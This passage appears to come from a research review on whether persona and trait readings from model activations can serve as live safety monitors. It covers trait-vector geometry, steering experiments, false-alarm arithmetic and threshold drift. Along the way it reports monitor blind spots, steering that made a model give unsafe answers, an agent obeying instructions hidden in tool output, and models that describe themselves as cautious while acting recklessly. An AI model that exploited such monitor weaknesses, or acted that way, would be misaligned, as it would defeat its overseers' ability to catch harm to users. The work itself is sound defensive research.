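The full collection has 57 sessions from 29 donors. In the comparison of 23 models, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points. The main analysis uses only the five questions about coding, and the full set of 25 gave smaller drifts for all but one model. Drift was often present at the first check and didn't reliably disappear when the software condensed the conversation. AI judges agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the benchmark's six linguistic measures, which don't use a judge, showed the same broad shift.

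The consequences were mostly minor. In chats without tools, some models became wordier and broke formatting rules, such as an instruction to output only one command. On a continuation of the same coding task, a model that had already worked through the long session used tools more accurately, which the researchers attribute to its knowledge of the task. A developer could check the formatting of each output with a simple rule, without measuring the persona. A short reminder of how the assistant should answer also restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested.

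A drawback of this method as a live monitor is that it needs extra questions, whereas *Nautilus Compass* checks text that agents already produce. Neither needs activations, so a persona monitor that reads them should have to show that it catches something these two miss.

### What sparse autoencoders are good for

The most direct evidence against using persona latents as detectors comes from work on sparse autoencoders. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises two large comparisons from 2025. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. A classifier using latents from Gemma 2 9B did no better than one using the model's activations directly, even when examples were scarce, labels were unreliable, or one answer was much more common than the other.

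Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods, including a linear classifier and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than a sparse autoencoder did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model talk about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

These findings make sense mathematically. An autoencoder calculates its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack. They often contain less, because the autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly. A developer who already knows the concept and has labelled examples doesn't need the autoencoder and can train a monitor directly on the activations.

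Peng and colleagues reply that these studies tested autoencoders on the wrong kind of task, because in each one the researchers had named the concept before they started. An autoencoder is more useful when researchers are trying to find the concept. If they want to know what makes people click on a headline, they can check which latents best predict clicks and then read the descriptions of those latents. The answer might be a familiar concept such as surprise, which is unknown only in the sense that nobody could have specified it at the start.

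This reply matters for unusual combinations because a linear probe can't learn to detect a fault that nobody has labeled. A developer with good probes for cyberattacks, weapons and reward hacking might still have none for a response that is warm, urgent and secretive. But the headline study had a known outcome to guide the search, the number of clicks, and so did Wang and colleagues, who could grade the model's answers for misalignment. A live alarm for unusual combinations has no outcome to predict, so its developers have to assume that rare profiles are more likely to be bad. The success of autoencoders in guided searches doesn't show that this is true.

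The monitor also may not need an autoencoder at run time. If warmth, urgency and secrecy are already on the list of traits, a separate probe could measure each one, and the monitor could detect a new combination of them from the probes' readings. The 2025 comparisons suggest that probes would often work at least as well as the corresponding latents. The autoencoder would be more useful in reviews of past conversations, where it could point to traits missing from the list. Once reviewers had confirmed a new kind of fault, they could collect examples and train a probe for it, so the persona monitor would be most valuable before that probe existed.

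### Problems caught within the same alert budget

A persona monitor has to catch problems that a probe and a text monitor both miss, without increasing the number of alerts people must review. Finding some real problems isn't enough, because the other monitors may already have found them.

Suppose reviewers can handle 1,000 alerts a day. A probe and a text monitor fill that quota and find 60 real problems, only three of them in the 200 lowest-ranked alerts. The operator replaces those 200 with alerts from a persona monitor, which contain ten real problems. If eight of the ten also appear in the remaining 800 alerts, the change finds two new problems but loses three, and the total falls to 59. The persona monitor would need to find at least four problems that don't appear in the other 800 alerts to be worth including.

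Feng and colleagues came close to running this test when they added a distance score to a safety classifier and caught more of the unfamiliar failures. But their score used whole activations instead of persona readings, and its false alarms on Swahili would use up the quota in a service with many Swahili speakers. A fair test of a persona monitor would also have to leave some kinds of fault out of the probe's training data, as Feng and colleagues did, because a probe has a large advantage on faults it has labels for.

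A persona monitor could send its alerts to a language model first, so that people saw only the most serious ones. Its readings would take little more compute than a probe's. If it escalated another 0.5% of traffic in Anthropic's system, the second stage's workload would grow by about a tenth. However, Anthropic's text classifier works because it has learned what misuse looks like. If a persona monitor flagged a strange conversation about a pension, that classifier would probably pass it as unrelated to weapons. The second stage would need a more general judge that could recognise harms its designers had not described.

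## Whether persona readings combine and reflect behaviour

An alert about a reply that is warm, urgent and secretive is reliable only if the three readings stay accurate when the traits occur together, but researchers usually find each trait's direction by studying that trait alone. Each reading also has to track what the model does as well as how it talks. There is fairly good evidence that compatible traits combine, but little evidence that clashing traits do, and those are the ones a combination monitor most needs to read. The evidence that readings reflect behaviour is weaker.

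### Correlations between trait directions

Most research on combining traits uses the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the average cosine between the five trait directions was about 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 in Gemma 3 27B, which makes the traits look almost independent.

However, an average near zero can hide strong links, because positive and negative cosines cancel out. If five of the ten pairs had a cosine of 0.4 and the other five had −0.22, the average would be 0.09. The average also depends on which end of each trait researchers measure. In every model Li and colleagues compared, the neuroticism direction had negative cosines with conscientiousness and extraversion. If they had measured emotional stability instead, those two cosines would have been positive in the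 same models.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, report cosines between pairs of trait directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a separate direction for each end of each trait. They call the directions "approximately orthogonal", but some pairs are far from orthogonal. The cosine is 0.75 for calm and dependable, 0.64 for outgoing and careless, 0.60 for nervous and careless, and −0.71 for calm and careless. The last two figures are largely redundant because calm and nervous are opposites. The researchers think these links come from stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable.

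Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, ran principal component analysis on the directions for all five traits in each of four models. The first three components held 93% to 96% of the variation. Five unrelated directions of equal length would already give 75%, because subtracting their average leaves four equal components, but the gap still suggests that the traits have a lot in common. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found a similar pattern with 385 traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where two components accounted for 59% of the variation. A profile of 50 traits may therefore contain far fewer than 50 independent readings.

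### From directions to a covariance matrix

A monitor needs to know how readings vary together across ordinary conversations, and the cosines alone don't determine this. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations in the reference set, the covariance between readings along directions v₁ and v₂ is

v₁ᵀ C v₂

Two persona readings can be correlated across conversations even when the cosine between their directions is zero. If v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), for example, the readings are the two entries of the activation, so if those entries have a correlation of 0.8, the readings do too. This could happen if a model represents warmth and urgency separately but usually answers urgent requests warmly. The correlation would equal the cosine if activations varied equally in every direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

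A small average cosine therefore doesn't justify treating readings as independent, and a developer can't use one average correlation for every pair. For example, if a reply is two standard deviations calmer than usual and two standard deviations less dependable, its squared Mahalanobis distance is 8.7 when the correlation between the two readings is 0.08, but 32 when the correlation is 0.75.

Overlapping directions cause another problem, because one trait can raise the reading for another without changing the behaviour. *PERSONA* allows a rough check. When Feng, Zhao and colleagues steered Qwen with the nervous direction at strength 2, its nervousness score from a language-model judge rose from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100, and its carelessness score rose from 2.8 to 18.2. The nervous and careless directions have a cosine of 0.60, so if the two vectors had similar lengths, this steering would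 have moved the activation about 1.2 units along the careless direction. Steering one unit along the careless direction raised the carelessness score to 83.8. A monitor would therefore have given the nervous replies a high carelessness reading, although the judge rated them only slightly careless.

Mahalanobis distance can correct for this only if the reference set contains enough nervous replies to show how high they usually score on carelessness. A well-trained assistant may produce very few such replies.

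### What the composition theorem assumes

In January 2026, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, published a theorem about when a model can express two traits together. It starts with an activation h, adds the full vector for trait i, and then adds some multiple λ of the vector for trait j:

h(λ) = h + vᵢ + λvⱼ

Let α be the cosine between the two vectors. If α is zero or positive, the model expresses both traits strongly once λ is slightly above 1 − α. A positive α lowers the λ required because the first vector already contains part of the second. If α is negative, at least one trait remains well short of full expression at every value of λ.

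Simple arithmetic shows why. If both vectors have length one, adding trait i's vector and λ times trait j's vector raises the reading for trait i by 1 + λα and the reading for trait j by α + λ. Suppose full expression requires a rise of 1. When α is 0.75, setting λ to 0.25 gives rises of about 1.19 and 1, so both traits are fully expressed. When α is −0.5, fully expressing trait j requires a λ of 1.5, which raises the reading for trait i by only 0.25.

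However, the theorem holds the amount of trait i fixed. In the same example, adding two units of each vector would raise both readings by exactly 1. The geometry therefore allows clashing combinations, but reaching them requires adding more of each vector.

The theorem's assumptions are less likely to hold when the push is larger. One assumption is that a trait's score changes in proportion to movement along its direction, with an error that may grow with the square of the distance moved. Another is that adapting a model to a persona mainly amplifies the part of the activation that already lies along the persona's direction. The theorem also requires each vector to produce nearly full expression of its trait when added alone. The linear approximation may therefore be least reliable for replies that combine clashing traits, which are the replies a combination monitor is meant to detect.

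The paper's main experiments test a method of scoring one trait at a time, not the theorem. Each score is based on where a model's default activation lies between its average activations for high-trait and low-trait prompts. The scores were very stable. For Llama 3 8B's neuroticism, their standard deviation across different sets of questions was about one point, compared with three points when a judge rated the model's answers. But the activation method gave a neuroticism score of 32 out of 100 and the judge gave 12, so a stable reading can still be a poor estimate of how the model's replies come across.

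### Adding traits in practice

*PERSONA* tests addition directly. In one experiment, Feng, Zhao and colleagues steered Qwen with the inventive and nervous directions, separately and together, and had the judge score three traits from 0 to 100.

| Steering | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
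| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Both traits were nearly as strong together as they were alone. Their side effects on carelessness also added up. The inventive direction raised it by 0.7, the nervous direction by 7.7, and the two together by 8.4. In another experiment, the researchers held the outgoing direction constant and varied the compassionate one. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1.

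These results support combining several readings, but the tested pairs were easy. The inventive direction has little overlap with the nervous or careless directions, and outgoing people are often compassionate. Neither experiment tested a pair with opposing directions, such as calm and careless (cosine −0.71). A monitor for a medical service would need to read that pair correctly, since careless advice is more dangerous when it sounds calm.

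The same amount of steering also had very different effects on different traits. At strength 1, the careless direction raised the score for carelessness by 81 points, while the self-interested direction raised the score for self-interest by only 4.9. The researchers attribute the small effect to safety training. The effect may not be small in other models or tests, because their method produced strongly antagonistic answers in Llama 3 8B, with a score of 4.75 out of 5. A developer would therefore have to calibrate each trait against actual replies, separately for each model. Measuring each trait in standard deviations wouldn't be enough, because that shows how rare a reading is but not how much the behaviour has changed.

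### One persona, two outcomes

Li and colleagues show that a persona's effect can depend on how it is given to a model. They defined 25 personas by their Big Five traits and gave them to four models, either through a system prompt of about 50 words or by steering. To steer a model toward a persona with several traits, they added the traits' steering directions together. They then sent the models harmful requests and used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to check whether the responses were unsafe.

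When a system prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B a highly conscientious and agreeable persona, 3.8% of its responses were unsafe. When steering was used to give it the same persona, 81.8% were unsafe, the highest rate for any steered persona on that model and higher than for a persona combining narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The unsafe responses were coherent and on topic, so the steering hadn't simply garbled the output.

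Li and colleagues found a partial explanation in the activations. Earlier research had identified a direction associated with refusing harmful requests, and in Llama the conscientiousness direction pointed away from it more than any other trait's did. Steering towards conscientiousness therefore also steered away from refusal. Li and colleagues still found a difference between the methods when they matched how strongly the persona came through in harmless conversations.

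This reversal appeared in two of six models. In the other, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, the steered persona gave unsafe responses 60.0% of the time, compared with 28.8% for a neutral persona. In Gemma 3 27B, every steered persona gave unsafe responses about 10% of the time. *PERSONA* also found no such effect in Qwen2.5-7B, where steering towards dependability only lowered the rate of unsafe responses from 25.3% to 24.9%.

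A monitor might give high readings for conscientiousness and agreeableness on both the prompted and steered versions of the persona. Li and colleagues don't report those readings, but they show that the two versions' activations were very different. At the layers most important for safety, activations from steering had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to 0.20 with those from prompting, whereas two different ways of prompting the persona gave activations with a similarity of 0.83 to 0.92. A profile limited to the Big Five could miss this difference, and adding a reading for refusal would probably help.

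The 81.8% figure comes from steering models towards a personality, which developers rarely do in ordinary chat, so it doesn't estimate the risk there. The results for prompted personas are more relevant and more encouraging. The danger rankings of prompted personas were broadly similar across the four models, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96 between pairs, and low conscientiousness was consistently among the riskiest single traits. But fine-tuning, like steering, can change a model's activations without changing its prompt, and nobody knows whether its effects would be more like those of prompting or steering.

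Li and colleagues also found that the safety effects of combined traits didn't simply add up. In Llama, the angle between a trait's direction and the refusal direction helped predict how dangerous that trait was when steered alone. The same approach failed for combinations of traits in Qwen3.5-9B. This is compatible with *PERSONA*, which measured how strongly each trait came through in the text. The nervousness and inventiveness of a reply may add up even if their effects on its safety don't. A developer therefore can't infer the danger of a rare combination from the danger of each trait, and would have to test the combination itself.

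### Describing risk and taking it

*PERSONA*'s judge scores a model's carelessness from its written answers, including answers about what it would do in an imagined situation. When a model acts on a user's behalf, its choices may not match how it describes itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four open-weight models while the models either answered questionnaires about risk or performed tasks that involved taking risks, keeping the two in separate contexts so that one set of answers couldn't influence the other.

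Some of their directions came from descriptions of a personality, either a specific attitude to risk or a Big Five profile. The researchers tested these in 40 combinations of model, method and questionnaire or task, and compared each effect with that of random directions. The description-based directions changed the models' questionnaire answers more than random directions did in 31 of 40 cases, but did not change the models' choices on the tasks more than random directions did in any of 40 cases. Directions derived from the models' own choices on the tasks changed behaviour in all 16 cases, usually by a large amount, but had no clear effect on questionnaire answers.

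A third kind of direction, derived from task-specific instructions, had a weak effect on both. Much of that effect seemed to depend on wording. After the researchers removed 12 directions linked to surface cues, mostly words about quantity, the instruction-derived directions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the directions derived from choices.

This is a concern because the standard way to find a persona direction is to prompt a model with a description of a trait. A monitor's "reckless" reading might then rise when a model describes itself as a daring investor but stay flat when it bets a customer's savings without comment. However, the study tested steering, and a reading can be a useful sign of behaviour without causing it. Kocielnik and colleagues don't report how well either kind of direction predicts risky choices in an unsteered model. They also studied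 only risk-taking, and the description-based directions in *PERSONA* clearly changed how the models wrote.

The study also suggests a better profile, with one reading for behaviour and one for self-description. When the researchers combined a direction that changed behaviour with one that changed self-description, behaviour and self-description moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-description direction, the model described itself one way and acted the other in 77.4% of cases. A model can therefore describe itself as cautious while taking large risks. The two-reading profile might catch this mismatch even if both readings were within their normal ranges. This is the strongest reason in this research for monitoring a combination. The developer would need examples of the model's choices to find the behavioural direction, but wouldn't need to label any of them as harmful.

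### Whose expectations define "unexpected"

Whether a combination of traits is unexpected depends on which traits are thought to normally go together. Geng and colleagues compared how traits are related in a model's activations with how people relate them. Their human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million anonymous participants rated fictional characters they knew on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". Two traits count as similar if the same characters tend to score highly on both. For the model data, they prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act out each end of a scale, often as a named character, and found the direction between the two in its activations.

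The model's pattern of relationships between traits had a correlation of 0.77 with the human pattern. The correlation was still 0.71 after the researchers excluded pairs of near-synonyms, such as "kind" and "caring", so these pairs don't fully explain the result. Naming characters in the prompts raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.78 on a matched set of 220 traits. The two patterns differed mainly on scales that make little sense for most characters, such as "Coke" to "Pepsi".

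This makes it more likely that people would understand a monitor's alerts. But a correlation of 0.77 leaves about 41% of the variation in the model's pattern unexplained by the human one. The human pattern also describes characters in fiction, where writers exaggerate traits and villains are common. A combination typical of a villain could be familiar to the public but still be very strange in a banking assistant.

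Stereotypes can also cause false alarms. In *PERSONA*, the outgoing and careless directions had a cosine of 0.64. A monitor that based its expectations on this geometry might flag a lively but meticulous maths tutor, even though many parents would want one. Estimating the correlations from the assistant's own conversations is safer, because post-training may have made lively, careful replies common. The monitor would then flag combinations that are unexpected from this assistant in this service. Human ratings would be more useful after a flag, to help a reviewer judge whether the combination would also surprise a user.

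Geng and colleagues also tested whether the readings match people's judgement of individual characters. They had Qwen process quotations from 256 characters that they hadn't used to find the directions. For a typical character, the readings correlated at 0.33 with the human ratings across all 385 traits, and at 0.40 across the traits on which human and model patterns agreed best. Even for those traits, the correlation was negative for 7% of the characters.

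The researchers trace those failures to characters whose speech differs from their personality. Little John, Robin Hood's companion, speaks bluntly, so Qwen's readings made him seem cold and self-interested, while people who know the story consider him warm. A swindler who writes affectionately to a pensioner could produce the reverse error. The monitor would correctly detect warm language, but a reviewer might take the warmth as evidence of good intentions. A combination alert could still work here, because warm language is part of the pattern that triggers it.

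### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would have to produce trait combinations without steering, measure what the model does, and check whether a joint score predicts behaviour better than the separate readings. Researchers could use an open-weight model and 12 traits, which form 66 pairs. Setting each trait in a pair high or low gives 264 combinations, and 50 conversations for each would make 13,200. Researchers could create one such set with system prompts, another through gradual pressure from simulated users, and a third by fine-tuning, for a total of 39,600 conversations. That number would be manageable, since Lu and colleagues collected about 330,000 role-play responses per model for the Assistant Axis.

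Every conversation should include a task with a recorded outcome. For instance, the model might manage a simulated savings account, with a log of whether it concealed a loss or took risks the customer had forbidden. People who couldn't see the readings would rate the traits in the text. The researchers would find two sets of directions, one from trait descriptions and one from the model's choices on separate tasks.

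Researchers could first use conversations with a single strong trait to predict the readings for each pair. If the predictions held for inventive and nervous but failed for calm and careless, the linear approximation would be too limited for this purpose. Comparing the readings with the human ratings and the task logs would then show whether each direction tracked language, behaviour or both. Comparing conversations with similar profiles from prompted and fine-tuned personas would show whether the two kinds of persona carry the same risk.

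The most important test would use only conversations in which every individual reading was within its normal range. Researchers would fit a joint score to a separate set of ordinary conversations, then check how well it ranked harmful outcomes above harmless ones in the test conversations. They would compare it with a version of the score that treated the traits as independent and with a language model that read only the text. If the joint score did no better than the independent version, a developer could drop the correlations and keep simple limits on each trait. If it did better than both on combinations and origins not used in its design, developers would have good reason to try it on live traffic.

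## How often an unusual combination is harmless

Almost all live traffic is harmless, so even with an accurate joint score, most alerts would be about harmless conversations. The threshold makes some of these false alarms unavoidable. If the operator sets it at a score that one ordinary conversation in a thousand exceeds, the monitor will flag about one in a thousand even on days when nothing goes wrong.

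### The base rate

Take an invented service with 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Each day it raises 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is 90 / 10,090, or 0.9%. The general formula is

precision = c·h / (c·h + f·(1 − h))

where c is the share of harmful conversations the monitor catches, h is the share of all conversations that are harmful, and f is the false-alarm rate. Because h is only one in 100,000 here, precision depends mostly on f. Catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise precision only to 1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to 8%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about nine in a million.

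At a precision of 0.9%, one alert in 112 concerns a harmful conversation, compared with one conversation in 100,000 overall. But if each alert took five minutes to review, finding each harmful conversation would take about nine hours, and the service would need about 105 full-time reviewers.

The invented figures are close to the best that Kramár and colleagues measured for cyberattack requests. A probe they found through an automated search with AlphaEvolve flagged 0.1% of ordinary coding prompts and missed 9.74% of short attacks. However, it also flagged 5.37% of harmless security questions and missed 32.05% of attacks built up over several turns. Unlike that probe, a monitor that only measures rarity isn't trained on labelled attacks, so we can't assume it would catch 90% of harmful conversations. If rarity were unrelated to harm, the monitor would flag harmful conversations at the same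 0.1% rate as harmless ones and find one every ten days.

Probes for other problems have done much worse. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tests probes that detect errors in the calls language models make to external tools. When thresholds were set to catch 90% of the errors, the false-alarm rate averaged about 34% in models with 70 billion parameters and 50% to 60% in models with about 8 billion. At 34%, the invented service would get 3.4 million false alerts a day.

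A high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because it averages over every possible threshold and an alarm uses only the strictest ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that read an AI agent's activations and predicted whether the agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

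### A hundred features, 4,950 pairs

Some developers might prefer to check each pair of traits separately so that they can see which two traits triggered an alert. With 100 features, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If one in 10,000 ordinary conversations exceeds the threshold for any given pair, an ordinary conversation produces about 0.5 false alerts on average. The invented service would get about five million false alerts a day.

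These alerts would tend to cluster in the same conversations, because one feature's odd reading affects all 99 pairs that include it. At a false-alert rate of one in 10,000 per pair, about 39% of ordinary conversations would trigger at least one alert if the pairs were independent. With more overlap between pairs, fewer conversations would trigger alerts, but each would trigger more. To be sure of flagging no more than 0.1% of ordinary conversations whatever the overlap, the developer would need a false-alert rate of about one in five million per pair. Estimating a threshold that strict takes many millions of ordinary conversations. Groups of three traits are even harder to check, since 100 features form 161,700 of them. At one in 10,000 per group, the average ordinary conversation would trigger about 16 false alerts.

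A joint score such as Mahalanobis distance needs only one threshold, but each added trait makes it less sensitive to any particular pair. In the earlier example, a reply that was unusually warm and unusually lacking in candour scored 40 on those two traits. If the readings follow a bell curve, only one ordinary reply in a thousand scores above 13.8, so a threshold set there would easily catch this one. With 100 traits, the threshold for the same false-alarm rate is about 149. Ordinary readings on the other 98 traits would add about 98 to the score, for a total of 138, and a reply like this would cross the threshold only about one time in five. A short list of traits therefore helps under either method.

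Long conversations add false alarms too, as the earlier 15-reply example showed. For n independent readings, each with a false-alarm rate of p, Gao gives the chance of at least one alarm on a harmless task:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a harmless unusual combination appears in 5% of readings, the chance of seeing at least one is 40.1% over ten independent readings and 64.2% over 20. Readings from the same conversation usually aren't independent, and without that assumption the chance over ten readings could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A developer therefore has to measure the rate for whole conversations.

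### Harmless reasons for an unusual profile

Many users want a chatbot to behave unusually. Someone may ask for a sarcastic vampire who gives sincere career advice, and more original characters will have rarer combinations of traits. A fictional con artist should sound warm, urgent and secretive. Hostility readings may also rise without any role-play, as when a historian quotes a dictator's speeches or a moderator pastes in abusive posts for sorting.

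In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, drift also occurred when users disclosed emotions, asked about AI minds or requested a particular voice for a piece of writing, such as one that was "rougher, more ironic". These messages are usually harmless too. A bereaved person who writes about a funeral might get a tender, solemn and hesitant reply, which would be appropriate even though that combination of traits would be very rare in a reference set made up mostly of coding questions.

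The researchers also measured how well a user's message predicts the position of the model's next reply on the Assistant Axis. They used a small separate model to turn each of 15,000 messages into numbers that represent its meaning, then fitted a regression to those numbers. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

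An alarm based on this axis may therefore mostly detect the topic. An operator could find conversations about grief or AI consciousness from the user's text, without reading activations. The figures come from simulated users and four deliberately different subjects, so the user's message would probably explain less of the variation in a service with a single purpose. They also cover only the Assistant Axis, and individual traits may depend on the topic more or less than the axis does.

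A monitor could allow for the topic by subtracting the position predicted from the message and scoring only the remainder. If the R² is 0.77, the remainder has a standard deviation about 0.48 times the original, so a fall of 1.5 standard deviations that the message doesn't explain would become a fall of about 3.1. Unexpected changes of character would stand out more, and ordinary conversations about grief would stand out less. But the subtraction would also hide harm that follows predictably from what users write. If a model usually encourages users who describe delusions, the monitor would treat that encouragement as normal.

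False-alarm rates can also vary greatly between groups of users. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested text classifiers from an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards on harmless chemistry questions. The false-alarm rate was 1.50% on questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% on questions from GPQA, which is much harder. If research chemists made up 1% of a service's traffic and had the higher rate, they would add 0.26 percentage points to the overall false-alarm rate, more than the 0.1% total assumed for the invented service. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, presumably because they understood more chemistry. A better model wouldn't solve the problem for a rarity score, because research chemists' conversations are rare.

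A new language can have the same effect on a larger scale. The monitor described earlier, for example, flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations. A company that launches in a new country, or sells its chatbot to a chain of hospices, should therefore expect a jump in alerts unrelated to the model's behaviour.

Some false alerts come from automated messages. *Nautilus Compass*, the text-based drift detector published in May 2026, compares each incoming message with example sentences that describe good and bad working habits. It treated messages inserted by the software that runs a coding agent, such as notices that a tool had finished, as if a user had written them. Technical words in these messages, such as "timeout" and "ephemeral", matched examples of bad habits. The developers traced about 80% of the false alerts to such messages.

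They added a filter that recognises system messages by their markers and skips them, and estimate it reduced false alerts by 80%. However, they measured this on their own sessions, when only they and a small private group used the tool. They give no false-alarm rate for live traffic, so it is unclear how many false alerts remained. A monitor that reads activations could avoid part of the problem by averaging them over only the model's replies.

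### False-alarm rates on real traffic

The available rates from real traffic come from monitors trained to detect a specific harm. At the rates from the month-long trial of Anthropic's weapons safeguard, the invented service would escalate 550,000 conversations and issue 5,000 refusals a day. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the system's 0.05% refusal rate as a share of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries. The two should be nearly the same if harmful queries are very rare. Neither figure shows what share of the refusals were correct.

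Kramár and colleagues come close to a measurement on real traffic. Their ordinary test prompts included real requests, with personal information removed, and data from Gemini's training. The improved probe's false-alarm rate on these prompts was 0.7%, which would mean 70,000 false alerts a day in the invented service. The training requests came from one Google product and the test requests from another, so the figure reflects some change in users.

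The operator of a rarity monitor can choose any false-alarm rate, but the rate may not hold on new traffic. In Gao's test with hidden instructions, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. He calculates that a result like 18.7% had less than a 0.2% chance of occurring if the new tasks resembled the ones used to set the threshold.

An update to the model can immediately have the same effect. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 1%, then updated the underlying model without changing the probes or thresholds. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons. In one, it fell by at least half, which made the monitor too lenient. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

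If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC don't change, but more harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%.

This is fairly easy to fix. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold from the scores. In the nine comparisons from the first phase of their study, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Their probes scored prompts, while a persona monitor scores replies. An updated model may answer the same prompts differently, so the operator would need to generate new replies and check that they were still harmless.

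### The price of each remedy

The most obvious remedy is a separate reference set for each task, so that the monitor compares fiction only with fiction. This takes a lot of data. Gao gives the smallest number of independent harmless cases, m, from which an operator can set a threshold with confidence:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Here α is the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept, and δ is the accepted risk that the true rate is higher. With δ at 5%, an α of 5% requires 59 harmless cases and an α of 0.1% requires about 3,000. At an α of 0.1%, a service with 20 tasks in 30 languages would have 600 reference sets and need about 1.8 million conversations that the operator had good reason to think harmless. Even then, the threshold for each set would be its highest score, which may be too high to catch much. One of Gao's tests, on agents that use a web browser, had only 23 independent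 harmless cases. That was too few even for an α of 10%, which requires 29, so the procedure set no threshold.

The monitor also has to identify the task correctly. If a scammer says that a letter to a pensioner is for a novel, the monitor might compare it with fiction and find nothing unusual.

Another remedy is to wait for evidence from several turns. If random noise pushed 5% of readings over the threshold, requiring three high readings in a row would cut the false-alarm rate for any given three replies to about 0.01%. But most of the harmless causes described above last for more than one turn. Suppose 1% of conversations involve requested role-play, and each reply in them has an 80% chance of crossing the threshold. Even if those chances were independent, about half of these conversations would have high readings in all of their first three replies, so role-play alone would cause false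 alarms in about 0.5% of all conversations. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, so a user who stays on one subject will tend to keep the model in one place. Waiting therefore filters out random noise but does much less to prevent false alarms caused by a continuing topic. It also means that a user in real danger might receive three bad replies before anyone was alerted.

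A second-stage reviewer, like the one in Anthropic's safeguards, looks more promising. Anthropic explains that more false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it escalates an exchange instead of refusing it. In the invented service, a language model could check the 10,090 daily alerts before any person saw them. If it kept 90% of the correct alerts and dismissed 99% of the false ones, people would receive 81 correct alerts and 100 false ones, and precision would rise from 0.9% to 45%. If it dismissed only 90% of the false alerts, precision would be 7.5%.

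A second stage can plausibly dismiss 99% of alerts when the harm is well defined. In Anthropic's weapons safeguard, the second stage cleared about 99% of the traffic that the probe escalated. That rate is less certain for persona alerts, which need a more general judge. The two stages may also make the same mistakes. If both flag a model for playing a menacing character at a user's request, the second stage will do little to reduce those alerts.

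An operator can also limit the number of alerts people review, for example to the 500 highest-scoring conversations each day. This controls the workload but not the precision. If scores didn't distinguish harmful from harmless conversations among the 10,090 alerts, the top 500 would contain four or five harmful ones, and reviewers would never see the other 85 or so. The top 500 could contain even fewer, because elaborate role-play may produce the most extreme profiles. For example, after a popular film comes out, requests to role-play its villain could fill the quota for a week.

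Under a fixed budget, some groups can also have a higher false-alarm rate than others. In Gao's test with hidden instructions, a monitor that used only text had a false-alarm rate of 2.67% overall but 14.29% on tasks involving Slack, the workplace messaging service. Separate budgets for each group would limit this, but each would need its own reference set. Reviewing flagged conversations also reduces privacy, mostly for people who have done nothing wrong. If grief often produces unusual profiles, reviewers will read a lot of private conversations about grief.

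Finally, the monitor could learn from reviewers' decisions. *Nautilus Compass* lets users mark alerts as right or wrong. Each false alert multiplies the weight of the example sentence that caused it by 0.7, and each correct one multiplies it by 1.1, with a minimum weight of 0.05. This works well if an example is usually wrong for a reason that users can recognise. But at a precision of 0.9%, even a useful example would typically cause more than 100 false alerts for each correct one, and nine false alerts in a row would reduce its weight to the minimum. The tool offers some protection by testing the proposed weights on a set of prompts before it accepts them. Without a comparable test set of harmful conversations, a similar persona monitor could gradually stop detecting the combinations it was built to find.

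### A measurement that would settle the matter

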